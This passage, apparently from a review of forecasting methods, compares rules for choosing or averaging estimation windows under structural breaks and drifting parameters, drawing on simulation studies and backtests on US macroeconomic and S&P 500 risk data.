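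Andreou and Ghysels use this theory to convert window lengths from one sampling frequency to another. In the foreign exchange market, which trades around the clock, a window of 22 daily returns corresponds to about 374 five-minute returns. The number of observations grows by a factor of about 17, the square root of the 288 five-minute intervals in a day. The window's span shrinks from 22 days to 1.3.

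#### Why the rate does not give a length

The rule gives the best window only up to a constant, which is multiplied by T to the power 2/3. With 1,000 observations, that power is 100. If the mean rises by half a noise standard deviation over the sample, the best window is 200 observations. If it rises by one standard deviation, the best window is 126, and if it rises by two, 79. The constant therefore depends on how fast the relation is changing, which the forecaster doesn't know.

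Inoue and colleagues call the rate "not useful in practice" for this reason, and estimate the best window length from the data. In their simulations with 200 observations, the widest search covers windows from 51 observations to nearly the whole sample.

The forecaster can also let the coefficient change within the window by fitting a straight line to the observations and using its value at the end. This removes the lag if the drift is steady, but the noise variance is about four times that of a simple average over the same window. For the random walk with q = 0.0004, the best such line would use 274 observations and still have an excess error of 0.029, compared with 0.023 for the simple average. Inoue and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the length of the window matters more than the choice between a constant and a line.

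### Drift compared with a break

Under steady random drift, the best window length depends only on s and q. In the slow-drift example, a forecaster should use all the available data for the first 87 days and only the most recent 87 days after that. If the noise variance and q both double, as they might in a more turbulent market, the best length stays the same. If q quadruples and the noise doesn't change, the window should be half as long.

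After the mean jumps by one noise standard deviation, no fixed window length stays best, because the best length grows by about one observation a day. Under the formula for a single jump in the mean, which Pesaran and Pick (2010) also derive in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, an 87-day window has an excess error of 0.60 after 20 days and 0.27 after 43. By day 87 the window contains no data from before the jump, and its excess error is 0.0115. The error then stays at that level, while a window that kept growing would reach 0.003 by day 348.

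Giraitis and colleagues simulate two series and choose the window for each from past forecast errors. One series has a jump after observation 110. About 15 periods after the jump, the start of the window moves to observation 111, where it stays for much of the remaining sample. The other series is a random walk, and its window remains short throughout.

Yet the best fixed window can be the same whether the mean drifts gradually or jumps occasionally, because the derivation of qR/3 uses only the variance and independence of the steps. If the mean stays constant for long stretches and jumps up or down by one noise standard deviation about once every 2,500 days, at random, the variance per day is again 0.0004. The best fixed window is therefore still 87 days, and its average excess error is still 0.023.

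A more flexible forecaster could gain more when the mean jumps than when it drifts a little every day. A forecaster who recognised every jump at once and used only the data since the latest one would have an average excess error of about 0.003. With daily drift and normally distributed steps and noise, no method can do better than the 0.020 of exponential weights.

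## Rules for choosing a window, tested on simulated series

The formulas for the best window depend on the size and date of a jump, or the speed of a drift. A forecaster has to estimate these from the same few observations used to fit the model. Statisticians have therefore proposed rules that use only the data to choose a window or combine several. They mostly test the rules on simulated series, where they know the true change and can repeat an experiment thousands of times.

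### Testing for a break first

The simplest rule is to find the latest break and use only the data after it. Pesaran and Timmermann date breaks with Bai and Perron's method, which splits the sample where a split most improves the fit. A split counts as a break only if the improvement outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters. If a forecaster has 100 observations and the latest break is at observation 60, they estimate the model on observations 61 to 100 to forecast the next one. If the method finds no break, they use all 100.

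The trade-off rule starts from the same estimated break date but is meant to apply the theory of the best window. The forecaster estimates the coefficients and noise variance separately on each side of the break, puts these estimates into the MSFE formula, and calculates how many older observations to add.

### Comparing windows by their recent errors

Cross-validation chooses where the estimation window starts without testing for a break. The forecaster reserves the latest observations, for example the last 25 of 100, and checks which starting point would have forecast them best. For a start at observation 40, they estimate the model on observations 40 to 75 and forecast the 76th, then estimate it on 40 to 76 and forecast the 77th, and so on until they have 25 errors. They repeat this for every possible start, choose the one with the lowest average squared error, and estimate the final model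 on the data from that start to observation 100.

The length of the reserved stretch is also a compromise, because a long stretch favors windows that worked some time ago and a short one makes the ranking of windows depend heavily on chance.

The forecaster can also combine forecasts from different windows instead of choosing one window. Inverse-error weighting makes a forecast from each starting point and weights it by one over its average squared error on the reserved stretch. Pooling weights all the forecasts equally, so it needs no reserved stretch, only a minimum window length.

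These three rules can also use a break test, by considering only starting points at or before the estimated break. Pesaran and Timmermann try each rule with and without the break test.

### Simulations with a single break

In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a series depends on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on the previous value of a predictor, with a coefficient of 1. One of the eight experiments has no break, and the other seven have a single break. The samples have 100 or 200 observations, and the break comes after 25%, 50% or 75% of them. Each combination has 5,000 runs. The minimum window is 10% of the sample and the reserved stretch is 25%.

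The table shows results for series of 100 observations with a break halfway through. Each figure is the rule's MSFE divided by the MSFE from using all the data, so a figure below one is an improvement. The rules in the last three columns use no break test.

| What changes at the break | Post-break data, true date | Post-break data, estimated date | Trade-off, estimated date | Cross-validation | Inverse-error weights | Pooling |
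|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.014 | 1.030 |
| Persistence, 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.603 | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.623 | 0.761 | 0.666 |
| Persistence, 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.722 | 0.554 |
| Predictor's effect, 1 to 1.5 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.825 |
| Predictor's effect, 1 to 2 | 0.478 | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.670 | 0.546 |
| Persistence to 0.7 and effect to 2 | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.553 | 0.702 | 0.596 |
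| Noise standard deviation, 1 to 4 | 1.060 | 1.104 | 1.096 | 1.033 | 1.023 | 1.039 |
| Noise standard deviation, 1 to 0.5 | 1.030 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.026 | 1.003 | 1.017 |

Every rule is much better than ignoring the break when the coefficients change, and makes forecasts only 1% to 3% worse when nothing changes. With 200 observations, that loss in accuracy falls to 0.2% for the post-break rule and 2% for cross-validation.

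If only the noise changes, using all the data is best. The break test can then make forecasts worse, because a noisier stretch may look like a change in the coefficients. When the noise rises after observation 75, the post-break rule's MSFE is 21% higher than the full sample's.

#### Why the trade-off rule did slightly worse

The trade-off rule is based on the correct theory, but it does slightly worse than using only post-break data in every experiment where the coefficients change. An inaccurate break date explains only part of this, because even with the true date, the rule's ratio for the smaller fall in persistence is 0.610, compared with 0.603 for post-break data alone.

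The rule also needs an estimate of the size of the change, and an error in one direction hurts the forecast far more than an error in the other direction helps it. In the earlier example, where the mean jumps by half a noise standard deviation with 180 observations before the jump and 20 after it, using only the post-break data gives an excess error of 0.050. The estimated jump has a standard error of about 0.24. The table shows what the trade-off rule does with different estimates of the jump.

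| Estimated jump | Share of old data the rule would use | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error too high | 5% | 0.048 |
| Correct | 10% | 0.0475 |
| One standard error too low | 36% | 0.064 |
| Two standard errors too low | 90% (all the data) | 0.2075 |

The rule can gain at most 0.0025, and an unlucky estimate loses many times that. It does better than using only post-break data in just one experiment, where the noise increases, because it can then account for the older observations being more precise.

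#### Why pooling suits small breaks and tests suit large ones

Pooling allows for all possible break dates, so it avoids large mistakes but always gives some weight to windows that are too long. A break test leads to a single choice of window, which works well if that choice is right. The next table shows the results when the predictor's effect changes after 75% of the sample.

| Change in the predictor's effect | Observations | Post-break data, estimated date | Pooling |
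|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 100 | 0.863 | 0.791 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 200 | 0.704 | 0.764 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 0.400 | 0.563 |
| 1 to 2 | 200 | 0.319 | 0.548 |

With 100 observations, the test often misses the smaller change, and the forecaster then keeps all the old data. With 200 observations, the same change is easier to detect, and choosing the window with the test works best. Whether a break counts as small therefore depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the change.

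#### Late breaks and the shortest window allowed

Cross-validation is one of the best rules when the break comes halfway through the series but does poorly when it comes late. When persistence falls to 0.7 after observation 75, its ratio is 0.815, compared with 0.649 for post-break data. The rule sets aside 25 observations for the comparison and at least 10 for estimation, so its window can start no later than observation 65 and always includes at least 11 observations from before the break. The comparison is also distorted because, right after the break, every candidate model is still estimated mainly on pre-break data.

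Inverse-error weighting has the same restriction, and its weights differ little between good and bad windows. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and two windows have excess errors of 0.05 and 0.25. Their MSFEs are 1.05 and 1.25, so the better window gets only 19% more weight, although its excess error is one-fifth as large. In the same late-break experiment, the ratio for inverse-error weights is 0.884.

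Pooling does better, with a ratio of 0.732, because it includes windows as short as about 10 observations. Pooling only windows that start no later than the estimated break raises the ratio to 0.842, because almost all of those windows contain data from before the break.

Pesaran and Timmermann also simulate series with two breaks, after one third and two thirds of the sample. With 100 observations, cross-validation or pooling without a break test is best when persistence changes, and post-break data are best when the predictor's effect changes. They consider cross-validation up to an estimated break date the more robust approach. For late breaks, however, it does much worse than using only the post-break data. When persistence falls to 0.7, its ratio is 0.831, compared with 0.649 for post-break data.

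### Why averaging windows works

Pesaran and Pick study pooling mathematically, starting with a mean that jumps once. They prove that if the longest window reaches back past the jump, averaging forecasts over windows gives a smaller bias than using that window alone, because the shorter windows contain less data from before the jump, or none. The average is usually noisier, so it can still be less accurate than the longest window if the jump is very small.

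In one of their examples, there are 100 observations, the mean jumped 20 observations ago, and the forecaster averages the forecasts from all window lengths from 5 to 100 observations. The full-sample forecast misses 80% of the jump, while the averaged forecast misses about 50%. The following MSFEs come from their formulas, with jumps measured in noise standard deviations and a noise variance of 1.

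| Size of jump | All 100 observations | Average over windows | Last 20 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.018 | 1.050 |
| 0.2 | 1.036 | 1.028 | 1.050 |
| 0.4 | 1.112 | 1.058 | 1.050 |
| 0.75 | 1.370 | 1.160 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 1.650 | 1.270 | 1.050 |

For the jump of 0.2, averaging is more accurate than using only the data after the jump, even when the exact date of the jump is known. For the jump of 1, averaging removes only about 60% of the excess error from using all the data.

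Pesaran and Pick also simulate a forecaster who has to estimate the date of the break. With 20 observations after the jump, the MSFE from post-break data is 0.11 to 0.16 higher than from averaging for jumps between 0.1 and 0.75, and 0.01 lower for a jump of 1. At a jump of 0.1, using all the data would have been slightly better than averaging, so the loss there must come from runs in which the test declared a break and the forecaster discarded useful data.

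For a simple mean, pooling gives newer observations more weight, because the newest observation is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest. In this example, each of the newest five gets 3.2% of the weight, the 90th observation gets 2.4%, the 50th gets 0.7% and the 10th gets 0.1%. These weights are almost the same as those Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich derived by treating every break date as equally likely. Pooling is therefore a sensible choice for a forecaster who thinks a break has happened but has no idea when.

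The exact set of windows matters little. Averaging ten evenly spaced windows instead of all 96 changes the MSFE by less than 0.02 in this example, so a forecaster can use fewer windows when each estimation takes a lot of computation.

### Matching a forecast from a local line

Inoue and colleagues designed their rule for gradual change. It works in several steps:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test finds no change, use all the data.
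2. Otherwise, choose a preliminary window by cross-validation.
3. On that window, fit a model in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time, and take the values at the end of the line as estimates of today's coefficients.
4. Calculate the forecast that these coefficients imply for the current values of the predictors.
5. Estimate the ordinary model on windows of different lengths, and keep the one whose forecast comes closest to the forecast from step 4.

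The local line stands in for the unknown true coefficients because it lags less than a rolling average. Inoue and colleagues prove that in large samples the chosen window does as well as the best one. Their proof requires the preliminary window to be much longer than the candidate windows, which they do not enforce in their simulations.

Inoue and colleagues compare the rule with the older ones on 22 kinds of simulated series, again with 5,000 runs each. The table shows seven of these, for 200 observations and forecasts one period ahead. They report ratios of root mean squared errors, which are squared in the table to match the ratios above.

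| How the relation changes | Post-break data, estimated date | Cross-validation | Pooling | Inoue and colleagues' rule | Best window in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Persistence drops from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| The same drop, 10 observations before the end | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Persistence falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
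| Predictor's effect rises steadily from 1 to 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Persistence follows a random walk | 1.54 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Predictor's effect follows a random walk | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The rule is best under steady change, but it lowers the MSFE by only 3% to 5% compared with cross-validation, which is simpler. When a break occurs halfway through the series, the rule does slightly worse than using only post-break data. When the break is very recent, it does better than the other methods but still misses most of the possible improvement, because even its shortest window has 51 observations, 41 of them from before the break.

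The last column shows results when the window is chosen in each run using the true coefficients. It is not a realistic target because the results benefit from chance as well as from a suitable length. Sometimes a window with plenty of outdated data gives a good forecast because its errors cancel out.

When persistence follows a random walk, no feasible rule in the table beats using all the data, and the post-break rule does 54% worse. The random steps are small in this design, and Inoue and colleagues discard runs in which persistence rises above one, so persistence may change too little to be worth adapting to.

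A forecaster could also forecast directly from the local line. This gives a lower error than any of the rules when the mean rises steadily, but it is risky in larger models. For forecasts two periods ahead from 100 observations, one version has an MSFE more than ten times that of the full sample, even though the model's parameters are constant. Inoue and colleagues' rule limits this risk by making the final forecast with an ordinary regression on the chosen window.

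The same simulations include Anatolyev and Kitov's weighting method, which gives less weight to all observations before a break. For a simple mean with a break halfway through the sample, the method does as well as using only post-break data. In the larger model, it doubles the MSFE when there is no break. The increase is only about 6% at two periods ahead, so the doubling may be due more to a numerical problem in estimating the weights than to a general weakness of the method.

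#### When the predictors are estimates too

Djogbenou extends the rule to models whose predictors are factors, a few indexes that summarise many economic series. The forecaster estimates these factors from the same window as the coefficients, so changing the window also changes the predictors. Djogbenou therefore fits local lines to both the forecasting coefficients and the link between each series and the factors. The rule still selects the window whose forecast is closest to the one from the local lines.

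The following table gives MSFE ratios from simulations with 100 series and 100 observations. Each ratio is based on 1,000 runs and, as before, is the square of the published figure.

| Type of change | Treating the factors as known | Djogbenou's rule | Best window in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Break halfway | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Steady change | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

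Allowing for the estimated factors lowers the MSFE by about 30% in both cases with a change. However, these changes are so large that using all the data is an especially weak alternative. The factor's effect triples, the constant rises fivefold, and the links between the factor and the individual series become much stronger.

### Keeping the longest window that still fits

Another approach is to lengthen the window until the older data clearly make the estimate worse. Huang and Wang proposed this stability principle in 2025, and *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) adapts it to financial risk. The forecaster compares each window with every shorter one by checking how well both windows' estimates fit the most recent data in the shorter window. A window is acceptable if its estimate never fits much worse than the shorter window's own estimate,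 and the forecaster uses the longest acceptable window.

A threshold defines "much worse". Huang and Wang set it with a formula whose constants the forecaster must choose. Li and colleagues calculate it from the data with a bootstrap, which imitates sampling noise by drawing observations from the short window at random, with replacement. They re-estimate the model on each artificial sample and record how much worse the new estimate fits the original data. They then set the threshold so that 90% of these losses in fit fall below it.

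For a simple mean, the rule compares two windows by the squared difference between their averages. Suppose the mean jumped 250 observations ago and the choice is between windows of 250 and 500. The longer window's average misses half the jump. The bootstrap threshold corresponds to a difference between the averages of about 0.10 noise standard deviations, so the rule typically rejects the longer window once the jump exceeds 0.21 standard deviations, although the shorter window is already better for jumps above 0.09. The rule therefore favors long windows when the evidence is unclear.

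Repeated comparisons have the opposite effect, because they make a long window more likely to be rejected. Even if nothing has changed, a comparison with a much shorter window fails about 10% of the time, and a long window has to pass every comparison. Li and colleagues describe a stricter correction for this but do not use it in their simulations, because the comparisons overlap and the correction would be too cautious.

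Their simulations forecast the 95% value-at-risk, a level that losses should exceed on only one day in 20. Each series has 2,000 observations, and forecasts start at the 501st. The table shows the total forecast loss over these 1,500 observations, minus that of a forecaster who knows the true level, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Change in the mean | Bootstrap threshold | Huang and Wang's threshold | Fixed 250 | Fixed 500 | Fixed 750 | All data |
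|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 35.4 |
| Two jumps | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 72.6 |
| Two jumps, with changes in noise | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 59.8 |
| Smooth wave | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 57.8 |
| Random walk | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 26.1 |
| Geometric random walk | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 9.5 |

The bootstrap version is clearly best for jumps and for the smooth wave, but the fixed 250-observation window does better than it on both random walks. The jumps in the first two rows are large, at least two standard deviations of the noise. Huang and Wang's version often keeps windows that are far too long. Li and colleagues use constants from that paper's experiments without adjusting them to these series, so the comparison mainly shows how much the principle depends on its threshold.

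Li and colleagues also simulate a market in which volatility becomes more persistent halfway through. This change raises the typical size of daily movements about fivefold in the long run. The bootstrap version again has the lowest loss. The bootstrap here draws blocks of consecutive days instead of single days because one day's volatility affects the next day's.

### What the choice of simulated change decides

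The ranking of the rules depends on how the researcher designs the experiment. When persistence falls to 0.7, cross-validation narrowly beats the post-break rule if the break comes after observation 50 but loses heavily if it comes after observation 75, even though nothing else in the design differs. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters can hardly tell in practice whether a relation breaks or changes smoothly.

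How well a rule appears to perform depends as much on what it is compared with as on the type of change. The simulations by Pesaran and Timmermann and those by Inoue and colleagues compare their rules with using all the data, and neither set includes a rolling window of fixed length. These experiments show that adapting to change is useful, but not that an elaborate rule is better than a sensible fixed window. Li and colleagues do include fixed windows, but none shorter than 250 observations, the minimum under banking rules. For their random walk, the drift formula suggests that the best fixed window is about 80 observations, after allowing for a 95% level being noisier to estimate than a mean. Their definitions also suggest that all 1,000 runs share the same random path for the mean, in which case the random-walk result reflects only that path.

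Most of these experiments also simplify the forecaster's task. The model includes the right predictors, the noise is normally distributed without extreme outliers, and nothing changes between the last observation and the outcome. Pesaran and Timmermann score only one forecast per run, at least 25 observations after the break, so they leave out the difficult periods just after it.

Simulations also don't show how often relations change in practice. In Pesaran and Timmermann's experiments with 100 observations, cross-validation raises the MSFE by 3% when nothing changes and lowers it by 38% when persistence falls to 0.7 halfway through the sample. If these were the only two possibilities, cross-validation would help on average if such a break occurred in at least 8% of samples. If only the noise changed, it would never help.

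## Backtests on economic and financial data

With real data, nobody knows the true relation, so researchers can only compare methods with each other. The choice of benchmark therefore matters even more than in simulations.

### US output growth and inflation

Inoue and colleagues test their rule on quarterly US data starting in 1960. They forecast inflation and real GDP growth from 1984 to the third quarter of 2014. Some models use only past values of the series, and 28 others add a predictor, such as an interest rate or the money supply. The benchmark is a rolling window of 40 quarters.

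Earlier evidence gave good reason to expect forecasting relations to change over time. Stock and Watson had found that the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, improved forecasts of output growth from 1971 to 1984 but made them worse afterwards.

For output growth one quarter ahead, the rule lowers the RMSFE by 1.3% to 7.7%, or the MSFE by about 3% to 15%, in all but four models. Those four did not improve, and the RMSFE rose by more than 3% in two of them, both based on bank reserves. For inflation one quarter ahead, the change in the RMSFE ranges from a 1.1% fall to a 1.9% rise.

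The table shows some of the MSFEs relative to that of the 40-quarter window, calculated by squaring the published ratios. Window averaging here combines ten windows, ranging from a fifth of the available data to all of it.

| Forecast and predictor | Cross-validation | Window averaging | Inoue and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, own past only | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Output growth, federal funds rate | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
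| Output growth, term spread | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Output growth, energy prices | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Inflation, own past only | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Inflation, federal funds rate | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Inflation, housing starts | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Inoue and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more with output growth than with inflation because the output growth models have unstable parameters, while the inflation models have stable ones. They support this with a test for constant parameters, which they repeat at each forecast date.

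Stability alone doesn't explain the inflation results. If the parameters were stable, the rule should have used all the data and beaten the 40-quarter window. Under ideal conditions, estimating three coefficients on 40 quarters adds about 7.5% to the MSFE, compared with 2% on the roughly 157 quarters available on average, so the rule should have lowered the MSFE by about 5%. Window averaging often lowers it by that much, and it beats the rule in every inflation model. The rule may have fallen short because the break test reacted to changes in the noise, as it sometimes does in simulations.

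The output results fit the explanation better, but part of the gain may come from using more data. The rule's shortest permitted window grows with the sample and exceeds 40 quarters from about 1994 at the latest. The comparison doesn't include an expanding window, which would have helped separate the benefit of adapting from that of a longer window. Ordinary cross-validation also beats the rule in 20 of the 28 output models with a predictor.

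A model can also improve by a large percentage and still forecast poorly. The energy-price model improves the most, but its RMSFE is still 0.593. A model that uses only the previous quarter's growth has a lower RMSFE, 0.582, even with the ordinary 40-quarter window. The rule reduces that to 0.553, which is lower than the RMSFE of any model with a predictor.

The same problem affects the longer inflation forecasts. At a horizon of 12 quarters, the rule lowers the RMSFE of the unemployment-rate model from 1.065 to 1.012, but a model without a predictor has an RMSFE of 0.955 with the fixed window. The result for the employment-rate model is more convincing, as its RMSFE falls from 0.998 to 0.910.

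#### The 2007–2009 recession

During the recession, the rule does slightly worse than the fixed window in most output models, with a typical RMSFE 2% higher. Inoue and colleagues designed the rule for smooth change, and they attribute the worse result to an outlier. Their plot for the model with the federal funds rate does show one quarter with an unusually large difference.

That is plausible, but the recession lasted only seven quarters, so one outlier can decide the comparison. Testing 28 models adds little evidence, because 12 of them have identical errors in this period. The procedure for choosing lags had probably dropped their predictors. The simple model that uses only past growth still improves by 6%.

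These seven quarters make up 6% of the forecasts for the whole period but account for about a quarter of the total squared error of the simple output model with the fixed window. For the model based on bank reserves, which surged in late 2008, they account for about 85%. Cross-validation cuts that model's RMSFE during the recession by almost 80%, while Inoue and colleagues' rule raises it by 5%.

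### Rolling windows compared with all the data

Economists disagree about whether rolling windows are a good default. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, contrast two earlier papers. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, found that fixed rolling windows and exponential weights "consistently rank among the worst" methods, while averaging models and shrinking coefficients towards preset values were among the best. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, favored rolling windows.

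The number of coefficients may explain some of this disagreement. Clark and McCracken studied vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each of several series from the past values of all of them. With three series and four lags, each equation has 13 coefficients, including the constant. Under ideal conditions, estimating them on 60 quarters adds about 22% to the MSFE, compared with 8% on 160 quarters. For a model with two coefficients, the increases would be only about 3% and 1%, so it can use a much shorter window.

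Eklund and colleagues use a small model that predicts each series from a constant and its previous value. They test it on 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series and compare several methods against an expanding window. In one, called monitoring, the forecaster tests for a break every quarter and uses all the data until the test signals one.

An ordinary test is unsuitable for repeated use because the risk of a false alarm accumulates. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Eklund and colleagues therefore add up the model's successive forecast errors and compare the sum with a limit that allows for repeated testing. After an alarm, the forecaster waits for a few observations and then gradually shifts weight from the full-sample model to one estimated only on the new data.

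The table shows the MSFE relative to the expanding window for the median series, again calculated from published RMSFE ratios. The exponential weights have a forgetting factor of 0.95.

| Series and forecast period | Monitoring | Rolling, 40 quarters | Rolling, 60 quarters | Window averaging | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
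| US, 1975–1986 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Methods that emphasize recent data help forecast the UK series but often make forecasts of the US series worse. This is consistent with a break test on the full history, which finds breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US series. However, a forecaster could not have known the test results in advance.

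Monitoring rarely changes forecast accuracy much in either direction. Its median ratio of 1.00 suggests that the alarm made little or no difference for many series. Detection also takes time. In a simulation where the mean jumps by 0.8 noise standard deviations, monitoring lowers the MSFE by 2%, compared with 23% for a 20-observation rolling window.

Window averaging is the best compromise in these tests, but it doesn't always beat the expanding window. In the last US period, it is significantly better than the expanding window for 13 series and significantly worse for none. From 1975 to 1986, it is significantly worse for 12 and better for none. An average of three exponential schemes that discount old data faster, with forgetting factors of 0.7 to 0.9, has a median MSFE 12% to 47% above that of the expanding window.

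The results also vary widely around the median. For UK series from 2000 to 2008, the effect of the 40-quarter window on RMSFE ranges from a 99% reduction to a 51% increase, so a forecaster working on a single series can't rely on the median result.

### Stock-market risk since 2006

In a more recent backtest, Li and colleagues forecast value-at-risk together with expected shortfall for daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed the value-at-risk. The forecasts run from the end of 2006 to October 2025. The table gives their average score, where lower is better. Percentage differences between scores mean little because the score's zero point is partly arbitrary.

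| Period | Bootstrap threshold | Huang and Wang's threshold | Fixed 250 days | Fixed 500 days | Fixed 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| Global financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| COVID-19 crisis | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariff episode | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

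The bootstrap version has the best score over the whole period, but the best fixed window changes with each crisis, from 250 days in the financial crisis to 500 during COVID-19 and 750 in the tariff episode. A bank that picked the window that was best in the previous crisis would have picked the wrong one both times. In the tariff episode, the 750-day window beats both adaptive methods, although its margin over the bootstrap version is tiny and the episode lasted less than a year.

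These results support changing the window over time more clearly than the GDP backtest does, because they include both fixed windows and an expanding one. However, they do not include exponential weights or a volatility model. As with persistent noise in a mean, a short window may do well here simply because it follows recent turbulence.

The newest extension of Inoue and colleagues' rule, which covers models with estimated factors, has not yet been backtested on economic or financial data. Djogbenou tests it only on simulated series.

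### How searching over windows produces false findings

A researcher can easily rerun a backtest with ten window lengths and report the best. Suppose all ten are equally good, and chance shifts each measured MSFE with a standard deviation of 2%. If these shifts were independent, the best window would appear about 3% better than it really is. In practice, the windows share much of their data, so the shifts are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the illusory gain would be about 1.5%, which is still comparable to some of the improvements that researchers report for new methods.

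Searching across windows makes useless predictors more likely to look useful. If a researcher tests a useless predictor at the 5% level on ten independent windows, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. The chance is lower with overlapping windows, but still above 5%.

Testing only one window length avoids searching over lengths, but the result may then depend on an arbitrary choice. In Eklund and colleagues' US data for 1986 to 1997, the 60-quarter window is significantly worse than the expanding window for 14 of the 97 series, while the 40-quarter window is significantly worse for only one. From 1998 to 2008, the 60-quarter window has a lower median error than the 40-quarter window. A researcher who had tried only one length could have reached a different conclusion about rolling windows in each period.

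A poor benchmark can create a result in the same way. In the S&P 500 backtest, the bootstrap version beats the 250-day window in the tariff episode but loses to the 750-day window, so reporting only one of these comparisons would be misleading.

Changing the window length can also change the forecast period. With 200 quarters of data, a 40-quarter window allows forecasts for the last 160 quarters, while a 120-quarter window allows them only for the last 80. If the first 80 of those 160 quarters were unusually turbulent, the longer window would look better simply because its forecasts exclude them. A fair comparison uses the same forecast dates for every window.

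Other settings can cause the same problem. For the S&P 500, Li and colleagues set the constant in Huang and Wang's threshold to a tenth of what it was in their value-at-risk simulations. The smaller constant may be reasonable because the score and data are different, and they report how sensitive the results are to it. But a forecaster starting in 2006 would have had to choose the constant without seeing the later results.

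The same limitation applies to the medium windows that worked well for inflation in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the window again at each forecast origin, using only earlier forecast errors, or by fixing the whole procedure first and then testing it once on later data.

### Tests that account for the window

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, build the search over window sizes into the test. The researcher chooses a range of window sizes, for example from 15% to 85% of the sample, and calculates an ordinary test statistic for the difference in two models' forecast accuracy at each size. The final statistic is either the largest of these or their average.

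The researcher compares this number with a critical value calculated for the largest of many statistics. That critical value is higher than the one for a single test because the largest statistic tends to be high even when neither model is better. The test also accounts for the overlap between windows, which a simple correction for the number of tests would ignore.

The largest statistic can reveal an advantage that appears only within a narrow range of window lengths, while the average is better suited to detecting a modest advantage across many lengths. Rossi and Inoue apply their tests to exchange-rate models, where testing a single window might miss real predictive ability and searching many windows without correcting for the search might produce a false positive.

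A significant result shows that the models differ in predictive ability, but the forecaster still has to choose a window length. The length with the largest test statistic is not necessarily the best for the next forecast.

Giacomini and White's test compares the accuracy of forecasting methods as a forecaster would use them, where a method includes the model, the way of estimating it and the window length. Many earlier tests instead compare how accurate the models would be if the forecaster knew their true parameters.

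A predictor with a real effect can still make forecasts worse if the estimation window is short. Suppose the predictor and the noise each have variance one, and the true coefficient is 0.1. Leaving the predictor out raises the mean squared forecast error by 0.01. Including it means estimating the coefficient, which adds about 1/R to the error with a window of R observations. With 40 observations, estimation adds 0.025, so the forecaster does better without the predictor. With 250 observations, it adds only 0.004, and the predictor helps. The two methods break even at 100 observations.

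The researcher calculates the difference between the two methods' squared errors, or another measure of loss, at each forecast date. The simplest version of the test checks whether the average difference is zero. The conditional version also checks whether information available when the forecast is made predicts the difference. For example, if one window tends to do better after a quarter of falling output, the forecaster could switch to it after such quarters.

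The theory behind Giacomini and White's test requires the estimation window to stay bounded as the sample grows, so that estimation noise never disappears. This allows rolling and fixed windows but rules out expanding ones. Giacomini and White prefer rolling windows partly for this reason and partly because old data may no longer describe the present. Their argument is therefore compatible with Clark and McCracken's finding that rolling windows forecast poorly in a particular set of models.

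Because of this restriction, Giacomini and White's theory does not strictly cover the comparisons above by Inoue and colleagues, whose rule can return to using all the data, or by Eklund and colleagues, who compare every method with an expanding window. The test also does not correct for searching across windows, so a researcher who applies it to many pairs of windows and reports the most favorable pair still overstates the evidence.

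## Backtests on electricity: how long a single window should be

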